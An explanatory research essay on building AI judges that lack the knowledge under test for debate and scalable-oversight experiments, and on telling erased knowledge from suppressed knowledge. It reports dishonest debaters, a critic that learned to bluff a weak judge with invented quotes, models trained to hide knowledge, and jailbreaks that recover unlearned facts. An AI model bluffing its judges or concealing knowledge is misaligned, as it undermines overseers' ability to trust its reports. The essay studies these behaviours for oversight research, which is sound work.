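# Building AI judges that lack the knowledge under test: unlearning, data exclusion and knowledge cutoffs

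## What is a knowledge-limited judge, and what is it for?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor. Supervising here means training and checking a model by marking its answers right or wrong, rewarding good ones and criticising bad ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Current methods don't ensure that it will. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the model may learn only to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

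Researchers have proposed several remedies, and testing them requires a supervisor who lacks the relevant knowledge. People can fill that role, but they are slow and expensive, so experimenters often use a language model instead. A knowledge-limited judge is a language model that can read and reason but whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not hold the knowledge under test.

### Debate and consultancy

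One much-studied remedy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. The method relies on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If it is true, training models to win debates also trains them to tell the truth, but otherwise it trains them to lie skillfully.

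Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the model but hears from no opponent.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a judge who has never heard of the disease pellagra must decide whether it is caused by a lack of niacin or of thiamine. The first debater argues for niacin because pellagra spread among poor people who lived on maize but was rare among Mexican villagers, who ate just as much maize but cooked it with lime, which frees the niacin in the grain. The second debater argues for thiamine because people who live on a single cereal often run short of it, and the shortage damages the nerves, as pellagra does. The first replies that lime destroys thiamine, so if a lack of thiamine caused pellagra, the villagers should have been the sickest of all. The judge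 cannot check any of this from memory, but can see that the last point counts against thiamine and that nobody has answered it. In a consultancy for thiamine, the judge would hear only the second debater's case, and would have to think of asking whether anyone ate maize and stayed well.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people judged questions about short stories they had not read. With skilled human debaters, they chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued instead of people, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Consultancy is still worth studying because it resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps the single-model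 setting because a user typically reviews one model's answer.

### Sandwiching, with people and without

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to test methods for supervising systems that surpass every expert, whose work nobody would be able to grade. The test uses a task on which an existing model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. It is called sandwiching because the model sits between these two groups. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the method being tested, and experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. Bowman and colleagues use Cotra's example of people with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. These people are in the position everyone would be in with a more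 capable system, except that an expert can tell them afterwards what they got wrong.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions, and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, while chatting with an unreliable language-model assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The team assigned five people to each task but excluded one from each task's results for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. Someone who already knows the answers cannot serve as the non-expert, which was a problem even with human participants.

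Samuel Bowman, the first author of that study, also considered replacing the human non-expert with an intentionally weakened language model, which he called artificial sandwiching. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones on exam questions, or a model that can take in only a few pages at a time might cross-examine one that has read the whole document. His main reason was speed. A study with human participants usually takes several weeks to set up, each question takes at least tens of minutes of hard thinking, and the first design rarely works. With a model in the human's place, trying a new strategy takes a few hours. Michael and colleagues' study with people, for example, took nearly a year from pilots to final results for 413 debates and consultancies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also used model judges for reasons of cost and speed,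 and fixed answer keys again stood in for the experts.

Bowman had doubts about his own idea. Researchers would get no practice working with real people, or with the particular ways that people's aims differ from models' aims. It was also unclear that two models would be at odds. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one can simply ask the stronger one and believe its answer, which involves no oversight. Debate avoids this because one side has to defend a wrong answer, but that fix works only for protocols with a built-in adversary. Bowman found it hard to pin down which experiments would still work with a model in place of the human, and he kept the human version as his priority.

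In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the weaker judge and the stronger model it supervises have similar architectures and training data. The paper warns that the gap between humans and superhuman systems may lead to different kinds of failure. It also argues that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a judge trained on similar data to the debaters is the realistic one. That seems right when the supervisor is a model, but a knowledge-limited judge is for the case where the supervisor is a person.

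### When the judge has read the textbook

A capable language model has been trained on most textbooks, and very likely on many of the benchmarks that supply experimenters' questions. When such a model judges the pellagra debate and picks niacin, its verdict may not depend at all on the argument about lime. Michael and colleagues used only human judges, but they noted that a model judge might answer from its parameters instead of relying on the debate, because their stories were in the public domain and so probably in GPT-4's training data. When debaters are trained on a judge's verdicts, a verdict that does not depend on what they write gives them no signal to improve by.

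Experimenters can measure the problem by asking the judge the question before it sees any argument. The share it answers correctly is its naive accuracy. A high naive accuracy can hide the benefit of debate. Suppose a judge knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest. Its naive accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, or 85% when *k* is 70%. That is about the lowest naive accuracy that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded for commercial model judges whose prompts did not tell them what to believe about the topic. Now suppose debate takes a judge with no knowledge from 50% to 80%. The judge that knows 70% of the answers improves only from 85% to 94%, so a benefit of thirty points looks like nine. If false arguments also persuade it to abandon one in ten of the answers it knew,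 it finishes at 87%, and the experimenter may well report that debate has almost no effect.

Carro and colleagues ask each judge for its belief before the debate, which shows which verdicts changed and in what direction. This is worth doing, but subtracting the starting score does not remove the judge's knowledge. Using only questions that a well-read model cannot answer does not solve the problem either. Those questions are unlikely to be a fair sample, since many are probably obscure or badly written, and the model usually still knows the surrounding subject. A judge that does not know what causes pellagra, but knows that a lack of thiamine causes a different disease, beriberi, can dismiss a debater who blames pellagra on a lack of thiamine without weighing the argument.

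### What the judge must lack and what it must keep

The target has three parts: absent knowledge, intact reading and reasoning, and ordinary responsiveness to arguments.

Knowledge is absent when a model's weights hold no more about the tested facts than the weights of a model that never met those facts in training. A model with suppressed knowledge doesn't express a fact but still encodes it, and the fact may affect which of two arguments the model chooses. Instructing a model to pretend ignorance has the same defect, and models also follow such instructions poorly. The tested facts have to include related facts that would settle the question, such as the cause of beriberi, but only those a layperson would also lack. The judge can keep common knowledge, such as what maize is.

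The judge's reading and reasoning must stay intact because the argument about lime has several steps, and a judge that can't follow them will give a verdict that is mostly noise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that less capable models used as judges may be too limited to reason about the arguments in a debate. An experiment with such a judge could fail for reasons unrelated to the debate protocol.

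Responsiveness is a separate matter, because a judge may be able to assess an argument and still not do it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and once a critic took part the judges checked far less for themselves. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. The study covered only five pairings, and its judges could see the whole problem, so the result does not transfer directly to questions of fact, but it is a reason to test responsiveness directly.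 A good judge should change its view about as much as a sensible person without the knowledge would, neither believing every confident speech nor ignoring them all.

There is some tension between the first two requirements, because a judge that reasons well can work out things that nobody taught it. A model can arrive at niacin by three routes:

- It knows the fact, because training stored the link between niacin and pellagra.
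- It infers the fact. It never met the link, but it does know that lime frees niacin and that people who cooked maize with lime rarely had pellagra, and it puts the two together.
- It learns the fact from the transcript, because one debater states it and defends it well.

A debate experiment measures what the judge learns from the transcript, so the judge must lack stored knowledge of the subject under test but still be able to learn new facts by reading, such as a fact about vitamins. It is harder to decide how much the judge should be able to infer. Laypeople infer too, if only from the wording of the options, and removing every premise from which a model might work out the answer would also remove a good deal of common knowledge. A sensible standard is that the judge should infer about as much as a layperson could. Naive accuracy, the judge's accuracy before the debate, cannot show whether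 a judge meets this standard, because it counts remembered and inferred answers alike.

### Three ways to make one

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge. The experimenter collects a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep.

Data exclusion happens earlier. Developers remove text on a subject before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Alternatively, they arrange the training so that what the model learns from text on that subject stays out of the final weights.

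The third method relies on dates. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no text, so an experimenter can ask the model about later events. Researchers can also build a date-limited model by training it only on text from before a date they choose.

Shah and colleagues name unlearning and training-data filtering as ways to produce a model that lacks a particular capability. Their aim is to prevent misuse by giving most users a model without the dangerous capability and only vetted users the model that has it. Much of the research on these methods also has aims other than building judges. No published debate study appears to have used a judge made ignorant by unlearning or data exclusion, so any claim about how such a judge would behave in a debate is, for now, an extrapolation.

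## Why not hide the source, use a smaller model or invent the facts?

Unlearning and data exclusion both require extra work on the model itself. Experimenters can more easily keep a judge from the answer by hiding the text that contains it, choosing a judge too small to know it, or making up facts that no model has ever read. Researchers have tried all three and got useful results, but these are weaker evidence about a layperson who has to judge experts on a real subject.

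### Hiding the source

Much of the evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. The judge stands in for a non-expert because, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, repeatable tests with real experts and real non-experts are hard to devise.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with language models. They took questions about old science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and kept only those that unhurried readers always answered correctly but fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story did. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each with the full story, debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked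 a quote as verified when it matched the text. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, and was told to trust only verified quotes.

The model judge picked the right answer 48% of the time from the question alone, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. It reached 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. Human judges rose from 60% to 88% with debate. Guessing would also score about 48%, so hiding the story left the model judge with no useful knowledge of the answers, even though the stories may have been in its training data.

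It is less clear that the judge was weighing arguments. Khan and colleagues found that the judge did better when it read only the debaters' quotes than when it read quotes and arguments together. Arguments without quotes made it less accurate, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. Extra rounds did not help, which suggests rebuttals contributed little. Most of the benefit may have come from two models searching the story for the passage the judge needed.

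In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind team tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see all the text the debaters can. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability judged. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, while five others, including exam questions, school mathematics and logic puzzles, hid nothing. With a hidden article, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than alone. With nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 improved a little and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but the team thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

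The mixed results have two obvious explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. Debate may have lost its advantage because the judges could answer from memory, and the team did find that verdicts depended less on which model was debating when nothing was hidden. But removing the article also removed the verified quotes, so the cause may instead be that the judges had no evidence they could safely rely on.

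Hiding an article from a model does not guarantee that the model lacks the facts in it. One of the three hidden-article tasks used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the team warned that models had probably already learned many of those facts.

A layperson's ignorance also differs from that of a judge that hasn't seen a story. Once the judge receives the story, it can answer nearly every question about it, because it already understands people, motives and plots. Someone with no medical training who receives the right journal article may be hardly any better off, because they don't know what the terms mean, whether the trial was a good one or what ten other trials found. Sometimes no single quote can settle the question. In the pellagra debate, the judge has to combine a fact about lime with a fact about who fell ill, and a verified quote would show only that somebody had written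 one of them down.

Khan and colleagues recognised this limit. Their strong and weak models differed only in what they could read. They left open how well debate would work on scientific questions, where debaters would have to quote from a whole literature and could not easily cite some of what they know. The DeepMind team called the hidden text an artificial handicap and argued that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from ability and knowledge.

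### Using a smaller model

A small model usually knows less than a large one, so it might stand in for a non-expert. Khan and colleagues also tried this, having GPT-4 debate exam questions before Claude 2, a less capable model. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions alone, and they suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments.

Elasky and colleagues had much newer models to work with. Their judges had to say whether a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem was right, and the score that they used, macro-F1, needs some explanation. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate and completely useless. To catch this, macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. The score for right solutions is

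F1 = 2 × (right solutions accepted) ÷ (all solutions accepted + all right solutions).

For the judge that accepts everything, this is 140/170, or 0.82. The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using rejections instead of acceptances. It is 0 here because the judge rejected nothing, so the judge's macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 55 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.64.

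The table gives the results for the five pairings. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solved alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
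| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The sizes of the gains are fairly uncertain. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy.

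The judges' skill at the problems does not explain which judges gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, yet debate helped it a lot because it could check an objection to somebody else's solution. gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because puzzles and programs are different tasks. Still, Gemini 3 Flash comes close to what an experimenter wants in a judge, since it usually cannot produce the answer but can test an argument about it.

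Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which gpt-oss-20B failed to do this. The proposed program gave the right result for every whole number from 1 upwards but failed at 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, and in the row for 0 it entered a special rule that the program did not contain. It then rejected the objection with high confidence. In a case where debate worked, the critic objected that a program used the wrong minimum, and it gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge worked through that input and reversed its verdict.

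The judge could read the program in both cases, so neither result depended on a fact it had to remember. Elasky and colleagues report that the least capable judges were less likely to check anything and made more logical errors when they did. Careless checking may not fully explain the two failures, because the critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests a judge with weakened reasoning but intact knowledge. One copy of a model solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. Training rewarded each copy for convincing the judge. The training was then repeated with a handicapped judge, which had the same weights but no step-by-step reasoning and a visible response limited to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic learned to bluff by inventing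 quotes and accusing the solver of misreading the question.

Letting the solver reply to the critic made the handicapped judge's verdicts more reliable, though in preliminary tests a reply had not helped the ordinary judge. An experimenter who used the handicapped judge to model an ignorant person would conclude that ignorant people need to hear a rebuttal, even though the judge needed one because it reasoned badly.

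A small judge confounds any debate experiment in the same way. If it gains nothing from debate, the experimenter can't tell whether debate fails with ignorant judges or only with poor reasoners. The DeepMind team's weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing even on the hidden-article tasks, where the stronger judges did gain, although they couldn't see the article either. The experimenter also can't choose what a small model doesn't know. It may be ignorant of the subject under test or of things any layperson knows, or it may happen to know the answer.

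### Inventing the facts

A model cannot have learned facts about a place invented for the test. In 2026 an experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, with their states, politics and history. The experimenter also generated 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, read the description and argued for opposing answers. The judge, which could not see the description, was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

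The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the 318 debates before the 70B judge and 18.6% before the 8B judge. Neither judge knew anything about the continents, so knowledge of them cannot explain the difference. The small judge made about ten times as many mistakes because it was worse at following the debate. If the experimenter had used only the 8B model to stand in for a person who lacks the facts, most of those mistakes would have seemed to come from lack of knowledge.

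The experimenter then let the judges check a few facts. A judge could put claims from the debate to another copy of the 70B model, which had the description. It replied that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. These checks made both judges worse:

- With two checks, the dishonest debater won 9.4% of debates before the 70B judge and 26.1% before the 8B judge.
- With five checks, the figures were 5.3% and 23.0%.
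- With 20 checks, which the experimenter tried only with the 70B judge and on 39 debates, the dishonest debater never won.

The two judges made different kinds of new mistakes when they used the fact-checker. In about 60% of the debates that the 70B judge got right without checks but wrong with them, the fact-checker had denied something true or nearly true. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a state had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, and the fact-checker answered no, which counted against the honest debater. Most of the 8B judge's new mistakes were its own rather than the fact-checker's. It would ask about a true but irrelevant remark by the dishonest debater, learn that the remark was true and conclude that this debater was right. The judge had to choose what to check and could be misled by a poor choice,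 whereas in Khan and colleagues' experiment a program checked every quote.

The 70B judge's 1.9% probably makes it look better than it is. Khan and colleagues expected that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The dishonest debater could do that here when the judge had no fact checks, but it still almost always lost. A sample from the blockade debate suggests it lost because it lied badly. It accepted its opponent's facts about iron output and lost tolls, which a better liar would have denied, and argued only that they mattered less than they seemed to. The experimenter says a 70B model may be too small to build a convincing but subtly wrong argument.

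The judge may also have had other clues. In the same debate, the dishonest side called iron an inferior substitute for bronze, which a judge that knows some real history has reason to doubt. The right answer to the blockade question gave an exact figure for the lost tolls and the wrong answer gave no figures, so a judge might guess correctly from the wording. The experimenter did not report naive accuracy, which would show how often this happened.

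Better questions and better liars would fix some of this, but an invented world would still contain only what is in its description. Its experts know one page. There is nothing to find out beyond that page, and a false claim can contradict at most a few sentences. A false claim about vitamins conflicts with chemistry, hospital records and what whole populations eat, and an honest debater can use any of these against it. A lie about a small invented world is therefore easier to defend than most lies, and giving that world the depth of a real subject would require inventing a whole science.

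### What real gaps in a real subject would add

Suppose instead that the judge is a capable model that has lost, or never acquired, knowledge of nutrition science. It can follow the argument about lime as well as any other model of its size, and it must rely on that argument because it has no knowledge of what causes pellagra. The debaters have in-depth knowledge of the real subject and can argue from experiments, mechanisms and history. The experimenter can take questions from existing exams, whose answers experts have already settled.

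Such a judge would let experimenters study ignorance separately from weak reasoning. Ideally, they would show the same debates to two judges that differ only in whether they know the subject. Any systematic difference between the verdicts would then come from that knowledge. To measure the effect of weak reasoning, experimenters could handicap the knowledgeable judge, much as the mathematics experiment did.

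It would also let researchers return to the exam questions where debate helped the DeepMind team's judges so little, keeping the same debaters and replacing only the judge. If debate now beat the judge's unaided answers by a wide margin, the earlier judges probably knew too much. If it did not, the lack of verifiable evidence would be the more likely explanation, and the researchers could test that by letting the debaters quote from a textbook.

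A judge that lacks the knowledge under test would not improve the debaters. Whatever the judge knows, debate will look better than it is if the debaters are bad at defending wrong answers. This judge also would not represent every gap between people and more capable systems, which may reason better as well as know more.

The experimenter would also give up some certainty that the judge lacks the facts. No judge can already know the history of a newly invented continent, but one that has gone through unlearning was trained on the facts and may have kept more of them than its answers show.

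## How can one tell that a judge lacks a fact and is not just withholding it?

When a judge blames pellagra on a lack of thiamine, one cannot tell from that answer alone whether its knowledge of the true cause is missing or only suppressed. Researchers distinguish the two by examining the model's internal activity or checking how easily the missing facts come back, but an experimenter can first learn a good deal from the judge's answers.

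### Estimating leftover knowledge from naive accuracy

An experimenter can turn the earlier formula for naive accuracy, *a*, around to estimate *k*, the share of two-choice questions whose answers the judge knows:

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*a* − 1.

A judge that scores 60% before the debate therefore knows about 20% of the answers. Suppose it scores 80% afterwards. Its overall score rose by 20 points, but it could improve only on the 80% of questions it did not know. If it kept every answer it knew, debate raised its accuracy on the others from 50% to 75%. That 25-point gain is a better guide to what debate would do for someone who knew none of the answers.

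The estimate has a wide margin of error, because any error in *a* produces an error twice as large in *k*. With 100 questions, chance can easily move a score of 60% by ten points either way, so the judge might know anywhere from almost none to almost 40% of the answers. With 1,000 questions, the margin on *k* shrinks to about six points.

The formula also assumes that the judge either knows an answer or guesses. Unlearning might instead leave a judge that tends to pick the wrong option on facts it once knew. If that happens on a share *s* of the questions, then

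*a* = *k* + (1 − *k* − *s*)/2 = 1/2 + (*k* − *s*)/2.

Naive accuracy then depends only on the difference between *k* and *s*. A judge that knows 20% of the answers and reliably picks the wrong option on another 20% scores 50%, the same as a judge that knows nothing.

### A model that never learned the facts

A stronger standard is to compare the judge with a never-taught reference, a model trained the same way but without the facts in question. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by this standard. Unlearning is exact if the resulting models are statistically indistinguishable from models trained from scratch without the forget set (the data to be unlearned), and approximate if the difference stays within a stated limit. The definition has to be statistical because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

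*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies the same idea to a single fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training text gave that year. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. This condition is written I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

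The reference is needed because a model that lacks the facts can still infer some answers and do better than guessing. Yoon and colleagues point out that a lower score on the forgotten questions is not always better, because a model that refuses every question scores zero, while one that never learned the answers would get some of them partly right.

*TOFU* (2024), a widely used benchmark about invented authors, makes the comparison with a truth ratio. For each question,

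truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) ÷ (probability of a correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A ratio above 1 means that the model favours the wrong answers. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares all the ratios from the unlearned model with all those from a model that never saw the forget set. A model can fail because it gives the right answers too much probability or because it gives them too little. One weakness, which *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) demonstrates, is that the result depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer the experimenter scores. A pass may also mean only that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

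The main obstacle to building a never-taught reference is cost. For a judge that lacks nutrition science, someone would have to find every text on the subject in an enormous training set and repeat the pretraining without those texts. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) call this prohibitively expensive in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. Researchers who want a true reference therefore mostly work with small models and invented facts.

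### Checking the tests on models with known contents

Several tests are meant to detect knowledge that a model does not express. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked them on models that had been taught a known set of facts. The facts came from a list of 156 people with invented names, whose birth cities were spread evenly over 12 cities. Two small models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million), were taught the birth cities of 108 of these people, 48 in the forget set and 60 in the retain set. The other 48 people never appeared in training and served as controls.

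Kaleem prepared three kinds of comparison model, called anchors:

- The present anchor had learned the facts and still gave the right city every time.
- The absent anchor was a never-taught reference. It started from the same model and had the same training, minus the 48 people in the forget set. It named the right city for 2% to 6% of them, which is about what guessing among 12 cities would give.
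- The suppressed anchor had learned the facts and mostly stopped giving them, but still contained them.

The suppressed anchor depends on a language model's layered structure. Text passes through a series of layers, or blocks, and each block outputs a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the next block takes as input. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks and Qwen3-0.6B has 28. Kaleem applied unlearning only to the last block or to roughly the last quarter, and froze the rest. The frozen blocks process a question about one of the 48 people exactly as before, so whatever they encoded about the person's birth city is still there.

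Kaleem then put the same tests to all the models:

- Paraphrased questions ask for the city in wordings that training never used.
- The answer log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right city. Its unit is the nat, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read the city from the hidden state. Kaleem trained each probe on some people and scored it on others, so it could succeed only if the model represented cities in the same way for all of them.
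- The logit lens takes the hidden state from a middle block and sends it straight to the model's final output step, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.
- The relearning test fine-tunes the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much its accuracy rises on the other half. Fine-tuning on people the model never met provides a control.

Each test produces one score per person. Kaleem compared models using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random score from the tested model is higher than a random score from the never-taught reference, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the models, 1 means the tested model always scores higher, and 0 means it always scores lower. A useful test should give a value far from 0.5 for the suppressed anchor and close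 to 0.5 for a second never-taught model.

The models' answers did not reveal that they still held the facts. AUROC for the suppressed anchors was 0.52 to 0.55 on the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases, so an experimenter who relied on answers would have accepted these models as lacking the facts. The internal tests and the relearning test detected them.

Kaleem next applied the tests to models unlearned in the ordinary way, with no frozen blocks. The methods were NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to give the forgotten answers less probability, and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts the hidden states on the forgotten subject. RMU qualified only on Qwen3. Gradient difference, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set, did too much general damage to qualify. The table gives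 AUROC against the never-taught reference.

| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle blocks | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the tests disagree, because the facts seem gone when probed but return quickly in the relearning test. The gap is wide for RMU, though it comes from one run, and much less clear for NPO on Qwen3. With 48 people per model, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.06, and the relearning scores overlap the probe scores. Kaleem also uses a second scale, which sets the reference at 0 and the present anchor at 1. On this scale, NPO on Qwen3 scores at most 0.11 on a probe three quarters of the way up the model, but 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning.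 A model that already gives every answer has little left to relearn, though, so it is a poor marker for 1. Kaleem warns that this scale can be unstable, and ran the relearning test against only one never-taught model.

A measure that Kaleem used in an earlier, unpublished version of the study failed even on the known cases. It compares how far the hidden states have moved for forgotten facts and for control facts, and takes a large difference as a sign of removal. On GPT-2 it did not indicate removal for a procedure that provably erases everything a linear probe could read, and on Qwen3 it indicated removal in a case where the fact was known to be only suppressed.

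### Reviving the facts, and the need for a control

A probe and a relearning test can disagree because, as Deeb and Roger note, probes read what is in the hidden states and may miss what is in the weights. Probes find little knowledge in RMU models, yet people can still extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions. Although nobody fine-tunes a judge in the middle of a debate, relearning speed is still relevant because jailbreaks can draw out the remaining knowledge through text alone.

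Deeb and Roger designed their relearning test around facts that cannot be inferred from one another. They split each set into five groups of 157 facts, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Fine-tuning on the four groups cannot teach the facts in the fifth, so if accuracy on the fifth returns, the model must have kept them. To check the test, they built a model with hidden knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays, then trained only the second half to stop giving some of those birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place in the model.

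Facts that seem unrelated may still give clues to one another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in *TOFU*. Its accuracy on the other authors rose significantly, although it was released before *TOFU* existed and had never been trained on them. It had presumably learned something about how right answers differ from wrong ones in that set. Without a control model that was never taught the facts, an experimenter would mistake this for returning knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran such a control on their birthday data, and its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes the same comparison in principle, predicting that fine-tuning on harmless data will revive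 forgotten content in an unlearned model but not in a retrained one.

Tests that use prompts need a control too. Some researchers use a computer to search for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while the right answers that one such attack recovered on a biology test would take about 1,430 bits to write down. The prompt itself may therefore supply the answers. To show that this can happen, they optimised a string on a model trained to memorise the test, then put it in front of the questions for a model without that training, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

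### Reading which option the model recognises

One internal test suits debate judges well because they choose between options. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. The test uses questions that the model answers correctly and averages the difference between the model's hidden states at the right option and at the wrong ones. This average gives a direction in the space of hidden states. On a new question, the option furthest along that direction is the one the model recognises as correct, whatever it answers.

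When a model does not know the answer to a question, the method picks the right option about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer, the method still found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. For models whose training had made them conceal knowledge, the figure was mostly 85% to 93%. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the figure fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known.

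Dingeto uses this method to tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. It is useful for catching a judge that is only withholding a fact, but it is weaker evidence of erasure. Dingeto counts RMU as erasure because no prompt brings the knowledge back, although Deeb and Roger report that jailbreaks do. Dingeto also accepts that fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, and that the method cannot distinguish an erased fact from one the model never learned. A low reading shows that the judge doesn't recognise the right option in the usual way, but it does not prove that the fact is gone.

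Peleg and colleagues use a method that needs no options. They take the hidden state for a question about a subject such as Harry Potter and subtract the hidden state for the same question with the identifying names removed. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many such questions point in similar directions. Otherwise, they scatter. The method separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tried. That contrast is easy, though, because the books are among the most famous in the world and the authors do not exist. A judge for the pellagra debate would know the words "niacin" and "pellagra" and lack only the link between them, and nobody has shown that the method can detect such a narrow gap.

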